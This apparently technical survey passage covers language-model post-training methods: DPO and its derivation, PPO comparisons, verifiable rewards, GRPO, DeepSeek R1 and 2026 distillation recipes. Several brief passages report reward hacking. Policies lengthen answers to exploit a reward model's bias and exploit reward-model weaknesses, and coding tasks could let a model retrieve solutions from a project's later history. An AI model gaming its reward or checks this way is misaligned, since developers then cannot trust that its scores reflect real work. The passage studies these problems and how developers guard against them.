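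The doubters' best evidence was *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without comparisons between answers or a reward. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. To explain this, they proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people, so a few good examples should be enough.

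The 43% includes ties, so the judges still preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases. LIMA also doesn't show how much training on comparisons would have improved the same model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested that on Tülu 2, which had already had thorough supervised fine-tuning. They trained it on 14 sets of comparisons, and its score for factual knowledge never moved by more than a point, which fits the hypothesis. But the best set raised its scores by 8.6 points for following instructions and 12.7 for truthfulness, so good examples had not been enough.

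More careful sceptics accept that comparisons help and reject only the policy gradient. PPO has to train a value network, which takes extra computing, and it is sensitive to its settings, as *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. They think the gains come from the data, and that PPO is a compute-heavy and fragile way to obtain them.

### Imitating the best of several answers

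Rejection sampling, which Meta used for most of Llama 2's chat training, keeps the reward model but drops the policy gradient. The model generates several answers to each prompt and is trained to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. If a model answers a question well 20% of the time and the reward model scores good answers above bad ones, the best of eight samples is good 83% of the time.

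Developers still have to decide which answers to train on. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Choosing the best answer to every prompt gives five training examples, one of which scored only 0.6. Choosing the five highest-scoring answers overall drops the prompt with that low score and takes two answers to another prompt that the model already handles well. So a developer can either train on mediocre answers to hard prompts or neglect those prompts.

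Rejection sampling is closer to REINFORCE than it looks. If each kept answer gets a reward of 1 and each discarded answer gets 0, the REINFORCE gradient without a baseline is the same as the supervised gradient on the kept answers. Rejection sampling makes bad answers less likely only indirectly, by making other answers more likely.

Mukobi and colleagues turned rejection sampling into a loop. Their method, SuperHF, samples a batch of answers, takes one supervised training step on the best, with a KL penalty, and then repeats the process. They compared it with PPO on 7-billion-parameter models across a wide range of settings. Reward rose in 85% of the SuperHF runs but only 15% of the PPO runs, and the loss exploded in 37% of the PPO runs. GPT-4 rated the resulting models about equally, though SuperHF took longer to train.

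The software or the range of settings was probably partly responsible for PPO's very low success rate, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already made PPO work several times. But small groups had to use public software and guess at the settings, so the low success rate was still a problem for them.

### Deriving DPO

DPO goes further and removes both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They started from the same objective as RLHF, the average reward of a policy $\pi$ minus the KL penalty:

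$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The solution reweights the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in favor of answers with a high reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see that no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

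$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Putting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The expectation is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

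RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the policy that is best for it. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction: given a policy, it tells you the reward for which that policy is best. This looks useless at first, because nobody can compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. The usual loss for training a reward model then becomes a loss for the policy:

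$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer people preferred and $y^-$ the one they rejected. Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, and a developer can compute the two from the starting model in advance. The loss takes about four lines of code. Write $m$ for the quantity inside $\sigma$. The gradient is

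$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right].$$

A training step thus amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer and the reverse on the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ begins at 0.5, because the model is still identical to its starting version, and shrinks as the model learns the comparison.

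Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely and the rejected answer about 22,000 times less likely. For answers of 200 tokens, that is a change of only about 5% per token.

### What the loss does not control

DPO and RLHF aim for the same optimum, but a finite set of comparisons may not be enough to determine it. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each comparison. Halving the preferred answer's probability and quartering the rejected one's therefore improves the loss as much as doubling the preferred one's and leaving the rejected one's unchanged. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall during DPO. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that appear in no comparison.

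*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. The starting model writes answer A half the time, answer B half the time, and never writes C. In the only comparison in the data, A beat B. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever B has zero probability, so a policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always writes A. RLHF's KL penalty rules out the first policy, because the penalty is infinite for a policy that sometimes writes C when the starting model never does.

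Real models give every answer some probability, so the case is artificial. But Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, and DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer wasn't in the comparisons. PPO largely avoided the problem, although its reward model also overrated some unseen answers. PPO samples answers from the current policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to any new answers the model starts to produce, whereas DPO doesn't use the model's own answers.

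### From Zephyr to Llama 3

DPO took some months to catch on, partly because developers had to discover that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. In October 2023 the company Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The comparisons used for DPO came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated other models' answers. After a few hours of training, Zephyr scored higher than Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The Allen Institute for AI then used DPO on its Tülu 2 models. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, ranked among the best open models for chat.

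Zephyr's MT-Bench score was a little less impressive than it looked, because GPT-4 graded the benchmark and had also rated Zephyr's training data. By spring 2024, the Interconnects newsletter post *How RLHF works, part 2* was criticizing the many papers that reported absurd chat scores, including claims that small models beat GPT-4. Many of these models had mainly learned to write longer answers. The developers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, reported that DPO improved people's ratings but lowered scores on standard benchmarks.

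Meta's endorsement of DPO carried more weight because the company had used PPO on Llama 2 and could afford to use it again. When it announced Llama 3 in April 2024, Meta credited both PPO and DPO with large improvements in reasoning and coding. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published that July, describes a recipe without PPO. Meta had tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions, though the paper gives no figures for the comparison.

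Llama 3 is weaker evidence for training on a fixed dataset. Meta had dropped PPO, but it still trained on scored answers from its own recent models. It ran six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, collecting new comparisons of its latest models' answers for each round, and it used rejection sampling to produce much of the supervised data.

### PPO and DPO on the same data

Ivison and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 separately with PPO and DPO, using the same five datasets of at most 60,908 preference comparisons each. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher with every dataset, but by only 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

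The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues tried DPO on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. A team with bad comparisons could make its model worse, and changing the algorithm would not have made up the difference. On the best dataset, DPO reached 61.0 and PPO 62.2, so DPO achieved nearly four fifths of PPO's gain without sampling any answers during training.

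PPO can use a better reward model, but it gained little from one in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. When they chose the best of 16 answers from the supervised model, a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised scores by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for a 13-billion-parameter one. After PPO training, the larger reward model added only 0.6 points to the overall average, mostly through better school mathematics. Results were similar with Llama 3, where DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 65.8. (One sentence in the paper says DPO did better there, but the paper's table shows the reverse.) PPO was also sensitive to the choice of training prompts. Adding mathematics and coding prompts lowered its Llama 3 average from 65.8 to 58.9.

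Xu and colleagues found much larger differences. One of their tests used comparisons that put safety ahead of helpfulness. The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca's data, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%.

Much of DPO's trouble came from a mismatch between the comparisons it trained on and the model's own writing. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the same dataset before applying DPO, the share of safe answers rose to 71.8%. They then tried iterative DPO, in which the latest model writes new answers, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the result. After two rounds, 99.7% of the model's answers were safe, but it was still much less helpful than the PPO model.

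DPO did worst at competitive programming, where running a program against test cases shows whether it is correct. These are the results for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, as percentages of problems solved:

| Test | Supervised | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS, competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| CodeContests | 15.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

A model trained with ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests data solved no problems and wrote meaningless fragments of code. A score of zero suggests that the training run was broken, perhaps because of poor settings, so we can't tell from it how far behind a well-tuned DPO model would be. But the result does show that training without reinforcement learning can still ruin a working model.

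The same experiments also support the complaint that PPO is fragile. With a small batch size and a fairly standard implementation, PPO cut the success rate on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the policy added the last two points. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even the improved PPO scored slightly below supervised fine-tuning.

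The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different tasks and data. Ivison and colleagues tested general chat abilities with broad, high-quality comparisons and found that the algorithm made little difference. Xu and colleagues found larger gaps on tasks where the comparisons were a poor match for the model's own answers, or where a program could check each new answer. A win for PPO also doesn't show that its extra components are needed, since Ahmadian and colleagues found that the leave-one-out variant of REINFORCE beat both methods.

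### Fresh samples or a better algorithm?

Unlike DPO, PPO uses a policy gradient and trains on answers the current model has just written. A fair test has to change one of these and keep the other fixed.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models with IPO, a close relative of DPO, both offline, on a fixed dataset, and online, on fresh answers from the model as it trained. Online training did better at the same distance from the starting model. Neither the quality of the answers in the fixed dataset nor its coverage convincingly explained the gap, and larger models did not close it.

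Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, extended the test by comparing online DPO with GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value function. They started every run from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. In offline DPO, this model wrote all the answers before training began, while in online DPO the model being trained wrote new answers at every step. They also tried an intermediate approach, updating the model that wrote the answers only every few steps.

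They trained one set of models on mathematics problems with known answers and another on requests from real users, where a reward model scored the replies. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, here GPT-4o, prefers the model's replies to a fixed set of replies, corrected for length.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
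| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Moving DPO from offline to online gained 5 points in mathematics and 23 in chat, and replacing online DPO with GRPO gained nothing more. In this experiment, then, the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO came from fresh samples, not the policy gradient. The samples did not have to be perfectly fresh, since a version that updated the model writing the answers only every 100 steps scored 58.9 in mathematics. This matters for cost because many machines can write answers in parallel while training continues.

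On this result, the sceptics were right that a policy gradient isn't essential. But online DPO, like rejection sampling, is itself reinforcement learning in the broad sense. It also lacks the main practical advantage of ordinary DPO, which can train on a file of comparisons without generating new responses.

It also brings back some of the old instability. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly, and they had to change an optimizer setting to prevent it. In chat, updating the writing model every 100 steps was too unstable to use. In mathematics, answers sometimes collapsed to very short ones if the reference model stayed fixed. All these results come from one starting model, so the exact gaps may not carry over to others.

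*CroCo* (2026), a more recent experiment, found the opposite when it trained models in several languages on comparisons of their own answers. Offline DPO rose about 0.6 above its baseline and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. The paper attributes the difference to its external reward model. A model training online can keep finding new ways to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses the scores only once, to label the data.

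This is a reasonable warning about over-optimization, but an outside reward model can't be the whole explanation. Lanchantin and colleagues also used one for chat, and fresh answers helped a great deal. Their model's answers did grow longer during training, a sign that it was exploiting the reward model's bias toward length, so they corrected for length when choosing which version to keep. The *CroCo* effects are also small. For now the evidence favors fresh answers when the reward is reliable, or when developers watch closely for exploitation.

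### Who still uses DPO

In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert concludes that DPO and its variants are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but that developers of leading models still use them extensively because they are simple. He recommends them as the starting point for most people who want to train on preferences. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly argues that offline methods are considerably simpler and that it may be possible to prove they converge, even if they sometimes give slightly worse results.

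The clearest recent examples are two open models from 2025, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3, which use DPO as one stage among several. Both teams built comparisons by taking the preferred answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so they needed no human judge and no new samples from the model being trained. A year earlier, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 had included answers from the model it was training, on the theory that DPO needs them. The newer approach is based on the theory that the contrast between good and bad answers matters more than which model wrote them.

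In 2024, Meta used DPO for Llama 3 and Nvidia used it for Nemotron 4. Companies that keep their models closed reveal little about how they train them, so outsiders can't tell how many used DPO in 2026. Lambert expects DPO's share to fall. Developers now build reinforcement learning systems for reasoning anyway, and once they have those systems, using them for preferences too takes less extra effort.

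### Supervised data alone

Some recent models are trained without comparisons or reinforcement learning. In December 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a post-training stage that consists only of supervised fine-tuning, on about 10 million documents, compared with LIMA's 1,000 examples. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model was also trained on worked solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems.

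The table compares it with models trained by reinforcement learning. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | No | 80.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 67.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think, supervised stage | No | 68.3 | 43.3 | 58.0 | 67.9 |
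| Olmo 3 Think, final | Yes | 73.3 | 50.8 | 59.8 | 67.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 87.9 | 88.3 | 77.5 | 80.9 |

K2-V2 beat the final version of Olmo 3 Think on three of the four tests, though Olmo is a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters. Olmo's later training stages, which included DPO and reinforcement learning, raised its mathematics scores by 5 to 8 points and left its programming score unchanged. On these figures, good supervised data contributed far more than the stages that followed.

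However, K2-V2 got most of its example answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that had been trained with reinforcement learning, and it scored below that model on all four tests. MBZUAI avoided the expense and difficulty of reinforcement learning by imitating a model that OpenAI had already trained that way. A company trying to build the strongest model would have no stronger model to imitate.

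MBZUAI also went on to train its supervised model further. In January 2026 it released K2 Think V2, the same model after about 250 steps of GRPO on mathematics, programming and science problems whose answers a program can check. According to the model card for MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2*, the score rose by 10 points on AIME, to 90.4, by 13 on HMMT, to 84.8, and by less than 4 on GPQA-Diamond, to 73.0. The announcement, MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), also cites tests by the company Artificial Analysis in which the hallucination rate fell from 89% to 52%. Reinforcement learning thus improved K2-V2 considerably even after it had been trained on millions of another model's solutions.

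## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

The reward that improved K2-V2 came from programs that checked its answers. This kind of reward, called a verifiable reward, is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It removes two of the main burdens of RLHF, since nobody has to buy comparisons and no reward model has to be kept in memory or retrained as the policy changes. Once someone has recorded the right answer to a problem, a program can grade a million attempts at it for almost nothing.

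A check is also harder to exploit than a reward model. Finbarr Timbers, who had worked on reinforcement learning at DeepMind, told Lambert in a late 2024 interview that poor reward models were the major bottleneck. He liked verifiable rewards because they were more robust than "fitting another deep net". Lambert said that a verifier for everything would be no different from a reward model. The advantage therefore depends on the task. In mathematics, a correct final number is close to what the developer wants, but no simple program can check whether a eulogy is moving.

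Even a good check covers only part of an answer. On a question with five options, a random guess earns the reward one time in five, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Developers build many programming tasks from real software projects, and a project's later history may contain the solution, where the model can find it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a paper on an open model from the chip company Nvidia, describes how engineers prevented this by deleting all later changes from the model's copy of each project and blocking the commands that could download them again.

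### From filtered solutions to o1

Researchers trained models on checked answers well before the term "verifiable rewards" came into use. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model solve problems by writing out its reasoning. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model failed a problem, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. Accuracy on common-sense questions reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. On school mathematics it reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8%.

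Apart from the hints, this is rejection sampling with a check in place of the reward model. The mathematics result shows its weakness: a model that rarely solves a problem produces few solutions to learn from. By 2024, good pretrained models could already solve most school problems, so there were many more correct solutions to reward.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, it solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with longer reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems.

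Two months later, the Allen Institute published a complete recipe for Tülu 3 and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then preference training with DPO, then reinforcement learning with PPO on about 10,000 prompts, which Lambert, who helped lead the project, calls a small-scale run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this last stage looked like a useful but small addition. It raised the score on school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6 and on competition problems from 42.0 to 43.7, after DPO had raised the same scores from 76.2 to 84.3 and from 31.5 to 42.0.

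### Comparing answers to the same problem

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had meanwhile developed GRPO for a mathematics model that it released in February 2024. PPO's value function is usually about as large as the policy, and its predictions are hard to get right when solutions are long. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to the same problem and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

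$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. The rest of the update is PPO's clipped objective, with or without a KL penalty.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The weights depend on how many of the eight succeed:

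| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem gets a large positive weight, and a rare mistake on an easy problem gets a large negative one. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often when a problem is very hard or very easy for the model. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, and a model with a 95% chance will get all eight right 66% of the time.

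Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only sometimes. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi used pass rates to remove tasks that were too easy or had unreliable checks. The right set of problems also changes as the model improves.

Of PPO's four large models, only the policy has to stay in memory if a check replaces the reward model, a group average replaces the value function, and the KL penalty is dropped along with its reference model. Generating answers takes more computation, however, because the model has to write eight or sixteen full answers to every problem. GRPO runs can also fail in ways specific to the method, and developers have since changed several parts of the formula.

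### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with downloadable weights and a description of its training. A revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in Nature that September.

The more surprising model was R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained first. It started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), a short template prompted the model to write its reasoning and then an answer, and the model was rewarded for answering correctly and for putting the reasoning between the required markers. It generated 16 answers to each question. DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models because it expected R1-Zero to exploit them during such a long run.

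As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer solutions, checked its work and tried other approaches when one failed, although it had not been fine-tuned on examples of this. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final figure comes from Nature Asia's summary of the paper; the January version of the paper reported 71.0%. Because its pretrained base model already solved about one AIME problem in six, R1-Zero could start without the supervised training that MIXER had needed.

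R1-Zero's reward did not cover readability, and its solutions were hard to read and mixed languages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes the four stages DeepSeek used to try to fix this in R1. The team first fine-tuned the base model on readable worked solutions. It then ran GRPO on reasoning problems, using only rules for the reward, including one for staying in a single language. Rejection sampling from the resulting model supplied most of the roughly 800,000 examples for another round of supervised fine-tuning. The last stage was reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, using both rule-based checks and reward models for preferences.

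DeepSeek tested the model's mathematics and conversation after each stage.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 after first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

This extra work brought R1 less than two points above R1-Zero in mathematics. It mainly turned a good problem solver into a usable assistant, and the largest improvement in this respect came in the last stage, the only one with preference rewards. DeepSeek used those rewards for only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training could lead the model to exploit them. Over-optimization was still a problem in 2025, and DeepSeek dealt with it by keeping the reward model out of most of the training.

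The team also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, as ways to train a small model. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and fine-tuned another copy to imitate R1 using the 800,000 examples from the R1 project.

| Training of the Qwen model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
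|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Imitating R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Imitation worked much better and needed far less computing, but as with K2-V2, it depended on a stronger model to copy. Researchers still dispute whether reward gave R1 any ability that its base model lacked, and this result doesn't settle the question.

Other laboratories soon copied R1's methods. In September 2025 a researcher told Scientific American that R1 had been "quite influential" and might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). The simple reward was part of the appeal. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* (Science News) explains that human preferences are an imperfect target for this kind of training because they are subjective, whereas answers in mathematics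 and code can be checked.

### How much computing goes to reward

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) put the full training of DeepSeek's chat model at 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), of which 5,000, or 0.2%, went to post-training. Training R1 from the same base model, including training R1-Zero and creating examples, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 5% of the V3 total. The share for InstructGPT had been 1.6%.

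Reinforcement learning's share of computation is smaller when measured in operations than in GPU-hours, because the model writes one token at a time, which leaves much of a processor idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a processor's capacity, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the middle of both ranges, R1's share falls from 5% in GPU-hours to less than 3% in operations.

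The share has grown since. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart, without numbers, in which reinforcement learning took about as much computing as pretraining. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that its post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining.

The highest published figures for computing used after pretraining come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, and that post-training used more computing than pretraining that model had. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a launch graphic that attributes about 85% of the total computing to Cursor's own additional training. That share is not all reinforcement learning,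 since Composer 2, built on the same Kimi K2.5 base model, also went through further next-token training on code. These are specialized coding models, whose makers have good reason to use a lot of computing on tasks that tests can check, so the balance may be very different for a general model.

Much of this computing goes into long attempts that each end in a single score. Nvidia let its software engineering model take up to 200 turns and use up to 192,000 tokens on a task before hidden tests returned a reward of 0 or 1. Xiaomi trained a coding agent in about 120,000 environments, each with its own software to run. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI created 51.2 million isolated virtual machines while training and testing one model.

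*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the shift from ever larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning. The main objection to reinforcement learning is that it is extremely inefficient, since an agent may write 100,000 tokens and learn only whether it passed. Developers accept this inefficiency because they want the model to do something for which they have no worked examples, or none good enough.

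### Many teachers and one student

Adding more kinds of tasks also made training harder. Training a model to fix software could make it worse at conversation, which Xiaomi's report calls a see-saw effect. Nvidia found that when a model trained on everything at once, adding environments left each domain with only a few samples in a batch, which limited what the model could learn about any one of them.

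Several laboratories adopted the same answer in 2026. They train separate specialists from a common starting model, many of them by reward, and then use on-policy distillation to combine them. The final model, the student, writes its own answer to a prompt. A specialist in that subject, the teacher, then scores every token. In its simplest form, the advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

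If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the advantage is −2.30. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.41. This training signal is the KL penalty from RLHF, with the teacher as the reference model and no other reward.

The method combines the main strengths of supervised fine-tuning, which gives a signal for every token, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own writing. Because the student learns from its own text, including its mistakes, the method addresses the old complaint about exposure bias. It also needs fewer samples per prompt. Nvidia used 16 answers per prompt when training with verifiable rewards but only one for distillation, because additional answers brought no benefit.

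Xiaomi's results show how well one student model can learn the skills of several teachers. SWE-Bench Verified tests repairing real software faults, and BrowseComp tests finding hard-to-locate facts on the web.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
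| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched its reward-trained teachers in mathematics and programming but achieved only a third of the gain in web search. It became worse at creative writing, where its teacher was an earlier version of itself. The best search teacher had learned by supervised fine-tuning alone. Nvidia trained its search specialist the same way, so even in these recipes, reinforcement learning is not always the preferred way to teach a skill.

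A student can't simply learn from the strongest model available. In *MOPD* (2026), a separate paper on the method, Xiaomi's researchers replaced a 30-billion-parameter student's mathematics teacher with a stronger model of different origin. Training became unstable. With one version of the loss, two test scores ended below 1, compared with 51.8 and 64.8 under the original teacher. The original teacher had started from the same model as the student, so the two wrote in much the same way. This result gives laboratories a reason to train their own specialists even when a better model is available.

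### The recipes of 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained specialist models, fine-tuning each one and then training it with GRPO. It trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with different penalties for length. DeepSeek then trained the final model using more than ten of these specialists as teachers. This replaced the mixed stage of reinforcement learning that had merged the skills in V3.2. Estimating the difference between a teacher and the final model from single sampled tokens was noisy and often made training unstable, so DeepSeek compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

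For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model, which outputs one number, with the policy itself, which judged answers against written criteria. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to improve the policy's judging, and reports that this approach needed only a small set of human annotations. Nvidia kept RLHF for its chat specialist but had trouble with it, because larger policies had become better at exploiting weaknesses in reward models. It responded with a larger reward model that reasons before it scores. This model also learned from verifiable rewards, since its scores could be checked against known judgements.

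Nvidia's recipe changed quickly. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, describes training a single model with verifiable rewards across many tasks, then in a separate stage for software engineering, then with RLHF. Two months later, Nemotron 3 Ultra went through one broad stage with verifiable rewards, followed by two rounds of distillation. The second round included new teachers that started from the model produced by the first.

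Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose post-training centers on reinforcement learning. The training covered three areas (general, agentic and coding) at three levels of reasoning effort, with one teacher model for each combination, or nine in all. The South Korean company Upstage used twelve teachers, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), and sent each prompt to only one of them, so adding teachers did not increase the computing needed to score a batch. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, went through three consecutive stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

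Reinforcement learning is therefore standard in these recipes in that they all include a good deal of it, nearly always after some supervised fine-tuning and mostly on tasks that a program can check. The order and number of stages vary. Lambert writes that laboratories are "far from unanimous" in using distillation from several teachers, and Nvidia does not use it consistently even within one model family. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports that the Super model went through this kind of distillation after reinforcement learning and the Lightning model did not.

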